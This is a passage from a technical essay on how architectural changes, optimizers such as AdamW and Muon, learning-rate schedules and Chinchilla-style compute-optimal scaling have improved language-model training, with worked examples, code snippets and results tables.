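Alibaba's Qwen team used both methods in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They started with a model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, raised the constant from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and trained the model on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000. Then they applied YaRN to reach 128,000 tokens. After this step, the model's score on RULER, a test of how well models use information in long texts, fell from 88.9 to 82.9 at 4,000 tokens and from 79.5 to 37.9 at 32,000. At 128,000 it was 31.7. Changing the frequencies is a small edit, but this model needed more training, or another change to its attention, to use the added length well.

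Some developers leave position encoding out of some layers. Meta's Llama 4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, both from 2025, skip the rotation in every fourth layer. These layers still get some information about order, because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself and lets the hundredth attend to a hundred positions. They also have no rotation angles that could fall outside the range seen in training.

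### Grouped-query and latent attention

Long texts also take up memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With 32 attention heads of 128 components each, this takes 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per token in every layer. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With four sets for the 32 heads, as in the Qwen team's larger test model, the model stores only 1,024 numbers per token in every layer.

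The sharing reduces quality only slightly. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of sets from four to eight, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.979, a difference in loss of 0.008 nats. Part of that may come from the 50 million parameters this added. Latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sharing a single set of keys and values across all heads, introduced in 2019, made long contexts practical but worsened the results. Grouped-query and latent attention then recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. The essay describes such changes as very important but gives no figure for them. They would look useless or slightly harmful in a comparison of loss at equal FLOPs, because they save memory rather than computation.

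### The gated feed-forward layer

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero in the 2017 feed-forward layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers that instead compute two projections of the input x and multiply them component by component. The version that became standard is SwiGLU:

```
relu(x @ W1) @ W2                 # 2017
(swish(x @ W) * (x @ V)) @ W2     # SwiGLU
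```

Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first projection acts as a gate on the second. If the second projection is −3, the gated output is −5.3 when the first projection is 2 and only 0.2 when it is −4.

The new layer has three matrices instead of two, which would give it 50% more parameters at the same inner width. Shazeer therefore cut the inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With token vectors of 768 numbers, the old layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 parameters and the new one has 3 × 768 × 2,048. Both come to 4,718,592, so the comparison is fair in both parameter count and amount of computation.

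The test model was a small T5, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. Shazeer trained one of each kind for 524,288 steps:

| Layer | Inner vector | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | relu(xW) | 1.677 |
| Swish | swish(xW) | 1.683 |
| Bilinear | xW · xV | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | swish(xW) · xV | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | gelu(xW) · xV | 1.633 |

Replacing ReLU with Swish alone didn't help, but the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, gets about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer also trained four shorter runs of each type. SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053, while repeated runs of the same layer varied by 0.01 or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After fine-tuning, the average score on the SuperGLUE language tests was 74.6 with SwiGLU, compared with 72.8 with ReLU.

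When Shazeer trained the ReLU model eight times as long, its log-perplexity fell by 0.32, or about 0.11 per doubling. At that rate, SwiGLU's advantage of 0.041 is roughly equivalent to training for 1.3 times as many steps. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of a factor of 1.17 over a GELU layer on their much smaller model. Multiplying this by the 1.44 for RoPE would give about 1.7, but when they combined several such changes, the total gain was well below the product of the individual gains.

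Shazeer did not explain why gated layers work, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The layers still did well in a 2021 retest of transformer modifications, and most open models now use them.

In *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, Queiruga (2026) proposes that gated layers help because they can follow smooth curves more closely. A ReLU layer approximates a function with straight pieces, while a gated layer multiplies two linear functions of x, so its pieces can be parabolas. For a function of one variable, doubling the number of neurons should cut the error by a factor of 4 with ReLU and 8 with the gate. This means the error should scale as the number of neurons to the power −2 and −3, respectively, and Queiruga measured close matches of −2.13 and −3.08.

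The theory fits Shazeer's good result for the bilinear layer. But Queiruga tested it on small function-fitting problems, and on the one with the most inputs, predicting Californian house prices, the two layers improved at the same rate. If gating made language models improve at the faster rate the theory predicts, its compute-equivalent gain should grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between transformers with and without the newer parts, so gating didn't seem to have this effect, at least at the small sizes they tested.

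### A gate on attention

The Qwen team added a similar multiplication to the attention layer. If y is the output of the attention heads and x the layer's input, the edit is

```
y = y * sigmoid(x @ W_gate)
```

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants on models of two sizes. On a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop of 0.045 nats in loss. MMLU rose from 58.8 to 60.8, and running time increased by less than 2%. The gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953. A version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792.

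Unlike Shazeer, the team tested possible reasons for the gain. In ordinary attention, one matrix makes the values and another processes the heads' output, with only a weighted average between them. For a given set of averaging weights, the two therefore act as a single, rather restricted matrix. The gate puts a nonlinear step between them. Normalizing each head's output at the same point, also a nonlinear step, reached 5.847, about two thirds of the gate's gain. A gate placed after the second matrix had almost no effect.

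The other reason is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must assign attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In the ungated model, 46.7% of attention went to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Adding a gate, which can shrink a head's output to nearly zero, reduced that share to 4.8%. When the team restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could no longer shut a head off, perplexity rose to 5.900 and the sink returned.

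The size of the gain depended a lot on the set-up. The team also trained dense models (those without experts) with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward layer to make room for the gate. Over 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered the loss by only 0.008 nats, too little to tell apart from chance with one run of each model. In a deeper model trained with a larger batch, it lowered the loss by 0.036 nats, and the gated model could also be trained at a higher learning rate that made the ungated model diverge. The gate also improved results on long texts. After the team extended the context window with YaRN, the gated model scored 72.9 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 37.9 without the gate, and 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7.

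### Mixture of experts

In a mixture of experts, a small matrix called the router scores all the experts for each token. The layer runs the K experts with the highest scores and averages their outputs:

```
s = sigmoid(W_router @ x)
top = s.topk(K).indices
y = sum(s[i] / s[top].sum() * expert[i](x) for i in top)
```

With four experts, scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and K = 2, the layer uses experts 1 and 3 with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Experts 2 and 4 take up memory but require no arithmetic. A model can therefore store many more parameters than it uses on any one token, and only the active ones count towards its training FLOPs.

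These three lines don't train well by themselves. An expert that the router picks often gets more training, so it improves and is picked even more, while others learn little. The chips that hold the popular experts also become a bottleneck. A common remedy is to add a bias to each expert's selection score, which the training program raises after every step if the expert received too few tokens. The bias affects which experts are chosen but not their weights. In the example, if expert 2 has a bias of 0.5, its selection score becomes 0.7 and it displaces expert 3. The weights still come from the original scores, 0.9 and 0.2, so they are 0.82 and 0.18.

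Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that even this was not enough for stable training across their range of models. They rescaled the bias updates, normalized the router's matrix at every step, and added controlled random noise so that experts just below the cut-off were sometimes selected. They also kept a penalty for uneven use of experts within a single sequence.

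A large model's experts don't fit on one chip, so in every expert layer, each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. The software must overlap this communication with computation and divide the model sensibly among machines. Although the routing rule is a short code change, benefiting from it takes a large engineering project.

### How large is the gain from experts?

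Estimates range from less than 2 to more than 7. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and concluded that the figure is at most 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests perhaps 3, to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

The higher figure comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models, tuning settings separately for dense models and mixtures of experts. At equal compute, the loss kept falling as they used a smaller share of the experts, down to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. For a design that uses 3.1% of many small experts, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs. They tested this by training a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.855 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The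 mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

The gain also grew with compute. According to the fitted formula, it rises by about a quarter for this design with every tenfold increase. That would mean the benefit of mixture of experts depends on scale, unlike that of RoPE or SwiGLU in measurements so far.

By contrast, a 2022 study with a fixed data set found that routing helped less as models grew, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). The fixed data set may explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues found that the best mixture of experts for a given compute budget trains on more tokens than the best dense model. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that under some conditions extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling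 law, not the exponent, in which case the gain would stay about the same at every scale. The Ant Group result is the better guide to current models, because the team studied similar designs and tested its prediction at compute budgets well above those used for the fit.

All these gains are measured in FLOPs, which favours sparse models. Sarkar and colleagues also found that, at a fixed number of FLOPs, sparser models were always better within the range they tested, which went up to 98.5% of parameters inactive. They then fixed the hardware and time, at four machines with Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. Above 96% inactive, the machines lost so much time to communication and memory limits that they could not complete the planned computation. According to their model, the best design for that cluster was less sparse and would reach a loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one.

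## How much came from optimizers and learning-rate schedules?

Replacing the optimizer leaves the network's layers as they were, so any gain in training adds no cost when the finished model generates text.

### From SGD to AdamW

In the rules below, w is a parameter, g its gradient on the current batch of text, and η the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually keeps a running total m of recent gradients, called momentum. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, also keeps a running average v of the squared gradients:

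```
SGD     m = β·m + g
        w = w − η·m

Adam    m = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
        v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
        w = w − η·m / (√v + ε)

AdamW   m and v as in Adam
        w = w − η·m / (√v + ε) − η·λ·w
```

Dividing by √v makes the steps of different parameters similar in size. If one parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's stays at 10, SGD moves the second 10,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by about η. Adam uses more memory, since it stores two extra numbers per parameter and SGD stores only one.

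The last term in AdamW is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by the fraction ηλ at each step. Developers used to get a similar effect by adding λw to the gradient. In Adam, however, the division by √v then rescales the decay as well. Take two parameters that both equal 1, with typical gradients of 0.01 and 1, and let λ be 0.0001. The first decays by about 0.01η per step and the second by only 0.0001η. AdamW takes the decay out of the gradient, so both shrink at the same rate. The difference is one line:

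```
g = g + decay * w         # older way, before the averages
w = w - lr * decay * w    # AdamW, alongside the Adam step
```

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers of language models to use AdamW every time and never plain Adam.

### Adam against SGD

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, looked for conditions in which SGD can train transformers, which researchers had long believed it could hardly do at all. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. SGD with momentum matched Adam at about 33,000 tokens per update but was far behind at 524,000, while Adam's results barely changed.

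The larger batch also means one-sixteenth as many updates for the same text, so the team varied the number of updates separately. SGD kept improving with more updates and could match Adam even at larger batch sizes, but it needed much more text. At small batch sizes, SGD outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

These results count against a popular explanation that Adam outperforms SGD because text produces unusually noisy gradients, which SGD handles badly. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so they would widen the gap if this explanation were right, but Srećković and colleagues found that they narrow it.

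Adam's main contribution was to make large batches usable. At equal FLOPs and a small enough batch, its compute-equivalent gain over SGD is about 1, but nobody could train a large model with batches that small. The 1-billion-parameter run used about 16,000 tokens per update and took five days. At that batch size, a run on a trillion tokens would need 61 million updates, one after another. With 25 million tokens per update, it needs 40,000, and thousands of chips can share the work of each one.

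### Learning-rate schedules

Large updates make fast progress early in training but later keep the parameters bouncing around a good solution. Developers therefore raise the learning rate during warm-up and lower it again towards the end. For years the usual choice was cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave from the highest rate to the lowest over T updates:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

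The rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end. The whole curve depends on T, so a developer who decides halfway through to train for longer has already lowered the rate too far.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) uses a typical version, with a linear warm-up, a constant rate until 80% of the updates are done, and a linear fall to zero:

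```
def rate(t):
    if t < warmup:  return peak * t / warmup
    if t < 0.8 * T: return peak
    return peak * (T - t) / (0.2 * T)
```

The developer can extend the constant phase at any time, or start the decay from several saved copies of the model to see what runs of different lengths would have produced.

The numbers in the schedule can matter more than its shape. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) started from the settings published for GPT-3, which many optimizer papers use for their AdamW baseline. Changing only the peak learning rate, originally 0.0006, made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. For a 130-million-parameter model, the best rate it found was 0.008. Doubling that model's warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 updates lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, a difference no larger than the variation Kaplan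 and colleagues attributed to the random seed.

### Carrying settings to larger models

Developers can't afford to try ten learning rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so they tune a small model and convert the settings for the large one. Greg Yang and colleagues developed the best-known conversion, the maximal update parametrization (μP).

In a layer of width n, each output is a sum of n products of a weight and an input. Adam changes each weight by about η. For a given input, the changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling, and one update moves the output by an amount proportional to η·n. If the width doubles, the same learning rate has twice the effect. For the matrices between hidden layers, μP therefore divides the learning rate by the factor by which the width has grown:

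```
lr = base_lr * base_width / width
```

Under μP, a learning rate of 0.004 that works best at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096. The token embeddings keep their original rate, because each token uses only one row of that matrix, so no sum grows with the width. μP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d. Dividing by √d, as the 2017 transformer does, is appropriate when queries and keys are unrelated, but training aligns them, and the dot product of aligned vectors grows in proportion to d.

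Other rules cover changes that μP doesn't. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch grows. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the random error in the gradient, so doubling the learning rate keeps the random part of each update the same size. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for each important setting as a function of model size and training tokens. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best from a full search.

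These rules save compute otherwise spent searching for good settings, and they reduce the risk of a bad guess, which can waste half the compute of a large run. They do not lower the best loss a model can reach.

### Muon

Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced for the hidden layers of neural networks, treats a weight matrix as a matrix, whereas Adam treats it as a list of separate numbers. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Momentum matrices tend to have a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary update changes a layer mostly in a few directions. Muon orthogonalizes the momentum matrix, which means it keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to about 1.

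Computing the singular values directly would be slow. Muon uses the Newton-Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides the momentum matrix by its overall size to get X, then repeats the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

The effect is to replace each singular value x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Suppose that a momentum matrix has two singular values, 3 and 0.1:

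| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| After dividing by the overall size | 0.999 | 0.033 |
| Round 1 | 0.701 | 0.115 |
| Round 2 | 1.113 | 0.388 |
| Round 3 | 0.720 | 1.075 |
| Round 4 | 1.091 | 0.687 |
| Round 5 | 0.697 | 1.129 |

One direction starts 30 times stronger than the other, and after five rounds the two are within a factor of 1.7. The values don't settle at exactly 1, because Jordan and colleagues chose the coefficients to raise small values quickly. *DeepSeek-V4* uses eight such rounds and then two with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which would bring both values in the example to 1.00. The extra precision doesn't seem to matter much. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) got no better results from ten rounds than from five.

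The whole update takes eight lines:

```
def muon(W, G, M, lr, mu=0.95, decay=0.1):
    M = mu * M + G                                # momentum
    X = M / M.norm()
    for _ in range(5):                            # Newton-Schulz
        A = X @ X.T
        X = 3.4445*X + (-4.7750*A + 2.0315*A @ A) @ X
    X = X * 0.2 * max(W.shape) ** 0.5             # scaling
    return W - lr * (X + decay * W), M
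```

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot added the scaling and the weight decay. Without decay, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank on longer runs because some weights grew too large. The scaling is needed because the entries of an orthogonalized matrix get smaller as the matrix gets larger. For a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, their typical size is 1/64. Multiplying by 0.2 × 64 brings it to 0.2, close to the typical size in AdamW's updates, so developers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model, adjusting the scale for each matrix's shape instead of using one factor for all lowered the loss from 2.812 to 2.789.

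Muon stores one number per parameter, compared with AdamW's two. It works only on matrices, and developers normally use AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalization scales. PyTorch now includes Muon, so switching can take a line or two of code.

Muon's extra arithmetic per update doesn't depend on batch size. For a square matrix of width n, five rounds take about 30n³ FLOPs, while training that matrix on B tokens takes 6n²B, so the overhead is 5n/B. For a width of 4,096, that is 0.5% with a batch of 4 million tokens but 41% with a batch of 50,000. This helps explain the results of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which compared Muon with AdamW on small models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs, but AdamW was ahead on language models when they were compared by time. The standard version of Muon took up more than half of the training time.

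Muon is harder to use in large runs because they split each matrix among many chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. AdamW avoids this problem because it updates every number separately. Simply collecting the pieces for Muon is slow. *DMuon* (2026) describes software that makes complete training steps 1.5 to 3 times faster than this simple approach and brings them within a few percent of AdamW's time. As with mixture of experts, making a short rule practical at scale takes much longer code.

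### Moonshot's twofold gain

Jordan and colleagues estimated Muon's advantage in the amount of data needed at over 30%. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot estimated a much larger advantage. They trained dense models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and chose the AdamW settings by grid search. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOPs, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9.

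In their fitted curves, loss falls as compute to the power −0.052 with Muon and −0.054 with AdamW. Taken literally, this means that Muon's gain shrinks by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute. Rounding in the exponents alone could put the true figure anywhere from 4% to 12%, so these fits are a weak guide to much larger scales.

The team also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.2 billion of them active, once with Muon and once with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on HumanEval, compared with 29.3 for AdamW, and 19.8 on MATH, compared with 16.1. The two were almost level on MMLU, and AdamW was ahead on BBH. But these scores come from a checkpoint in the middle of training, before the learning rate had fallen very far, and the ranking of two optimizers can change as the rate decays.

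At larger sizes, Muon caused attention scores to grow out of control, the failure that query-key normalization prevents. For Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip. After an update, it checks the largest attention score in each head and shrinks the query and key matrices if the score is above a limit, 100 in this case:

```
if max_score > 100:
    W_q *= (100 / max_score) ** 0.5
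    W_k *= (100 / max_score) ** 0.5
```

If the largest score is 400, each matrix shrinks by half, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot tested the clip on smaller models and found that it didn't harm the loss, InfoQ (2025) reported. The full model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Motif 3* (2026) also uses QK-Clip. DeepSeek-V4 normalizes queries and keys directly, so it doesn't need QK-Clip.

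Muon has since become the usual choice for large open models. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that use it, while Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW. Some developers have refined it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports better results from orthogonalizing each attention head's query weights separately.

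Muon can also have side effects. In experiments on two small mixture-of-experts models, Hernanz found that it made the inputs to the first router more alike, so the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens early in training. Subtracting the average from those inputs removed the overload and barely changed the loss.

### The retest against a tuned AdamW

Muon is one of many optimizers claimed to make training about twice as fast. Wen and colleagues suspected that much of the claimed speed-up came from poorly tuned baselines, and compared AdamW with ten alternatives under equal conditions. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the commonly recommended amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

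They tuned each optimizer in three phases. In the first, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped, for each of six combinations of model size and training length. In the second, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between those combinations, on six more. In the third, they used fitted formulas to predict the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's final loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

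The fastest alternatives to AdamW, including Muon and a related method called SOAP, all treat weights as matrices. They were at most about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Nesterov AdamW, which only changes how AdamW mixes the latest gradient into its momentum, did about as well as Muon. Benchmarks also showed no gain after 193 billion tokens, when average scores on ten tasks were 67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

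This doesn't fit well with Moonshot's figure of 1.9, and the tuning may explain part of the difference. Moonshot used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for a model with 545 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates at 520 million parameters to be between 0.004 and 0.008. The two teams used different data and batch sizes, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests Moonshot's AdamW baseline could have been faster. A smaller study, *Muon* (2025), again found that Muon needed only 48–52% of AdamW's FLOPs, and the gain rose slightly with model size. It also transferred settings between the optimizers instead of tuning each separately.

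### Larger models and larger batches

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), including three of the same researchers, traced the shrinking gain to weight decay in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. In a network with normalization, doubling all the entries of a weight matrix often leaves the output unchanged, so only the matrix's direction matters. An update of a given length turns a long matrix less than a short one. Weight decay therefore controls how fast the direction changes indirectly, through its effect on the length at which the matrix settles.

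Their method, Hyperball, sets this speed directly. It gives every update a fixed length and then restores the matrix to its original length R:

```
W = W - lr * R * update / update.norm()
W = R * W / W.norm()
```

With these two lines, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gain grew with longer training. Without them, it was about 10% faster. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary versions. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This comparison is weaker than the one at 1.2 billion because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

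In the largest published test, Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at these sizes too. With 30 billion parameters and equal batches, Muon scored 73.7 on MMLU to AdamW's 73.4, and averaged 82.5 on mathematics to AdamW's 79.7. The two were level on coding. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, the team also gradually increased Muon's batch to twice the size of AdamW's, so the difference there isn't due to the optimizer alone.

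These runs count against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at around 7 billion parameters. They don't confirm a twofold speed-up, because the team reports no overall speed-up and reused AdamW's settings for Muon. The best-supported estimate so far is a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 times, for a fixed batch size and a well-tuned baseline.

Muon's advantage over AdamW was clearer with larger batches, as was Adam's advantage over SGD. AdamW got worse when Khona and colleagues increased the batch beyond 25 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon with 75 million tokens per update scored 74.0 on MMLU and 61.9 on coding, close to AdamW's 73.4 and 62.2 with 25 million. For a run of 3 trillion tokens, the larger batch cuts the number of updates from 120,000 to 40,000, so a company with enough chips can finish much sooner with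 almost the same number of FLOPs.

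## What did compute-optimal data scaling change?

Developers have to choose how large a model to train and how much text to train it on. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens, so with a fixed compute budget C, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can train on. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, while one that is too large trains on too little text to learn good parameter values. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget.

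### Two rules for the same budget

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters, N, grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens, D, as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that N and D should both grow roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by 3.2.

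The two rules lead to very different models at large compute budgets. DeepMind used about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For that budget, Kaplan's formula gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's first method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the optimal split in three ways.

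First, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 compute levels (C), it picked the run with the lowest loss at that point and recorded its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Both grew as C^0.50.

Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and spent each one on models of many different sizes. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, which they estimated by fitting a parabola to the results. These estimates gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. When they repeated the method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, the exponents for parameters were 0.50 and 0.53, respectively.

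Third, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from the limited amount of training text. This method gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

### Deriving the optimal split

The optimal split follows from this formula with a little calculus. Since D = C/(6N), the loss for a fixed budget depends only on N:

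L(N) = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point the derivative is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is proportional to the loss removed by adding 1% more parameters, and the right side to the loss added by giving up 1% of the tokens. If the left side is larger, the model should grow; if the right side is larger, it should shrink and train on more text. Solving for N and D gives

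N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in roughly equal proportion when their returns diminish at about the same rate.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Applied to three ways of spending that budget, they give:

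| | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's formula | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.036 | 0.325 | 2.05 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited data added about five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Cutting the parameters to a quarter adds 0.031 to the loss, but training on the extra text removes 0.088.

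Chinchilla scored 67.6 on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0, and 65.1 to Gopher's 54.4 on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. It also takes about a quarter as much compute to run. But the new split doesn't account for all of the improvement in scores. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss of a 680-million-parameter model. In a smaller but cleaner comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each. One had 2.80 billion parameters, near the size they recommended, and the other had 4.74 billion, near the size they derived from Kaplan's paper. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

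In code, the main edit changes two numbers. Both large models have 80 layers, so most of the difference in size comes from halving the width, which cuts the number of parameters to about a quarter:

```
width, tokens = 16384, 300e9     # Gopher
width, tokens = 8192, 1.4e12     # Chinchilla
```

The team also changed settings that depend on size, such as the learning rate and batch size. Finding the two numbers took over 400 training runs, and testing them at full scale took another run with as much compute as Gopher. The edit also requires a lot more text. Chinchilla's training made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 through its largest collection of web pages.

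### A mistake in the third method

By the published constants, Chinchilla itself should have been smaller still, because the left side of the condition for the optimum is 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20, in line with the first two methods.

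They didn't have Hoffmann's data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour. Their new fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two reasons for the difference. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants had also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second fault. It also explains their implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

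For Gopher's budget, the corrected formula gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. It also reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage in loss from 0.057 to 0.026, with predicted losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

According to the corrected formula, a model half or twice the optimal size for its compute budget wastes only about 15% of the compute. A model four times too large, as Gopher roughly was, wastes about half.

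### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run and measured the losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen. This makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length. Two later studies found that the schedule explains little of the difference, though theirs was a reasonable guess.

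Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one problem at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of their two data sets, the results were:

| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output matrix | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
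| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
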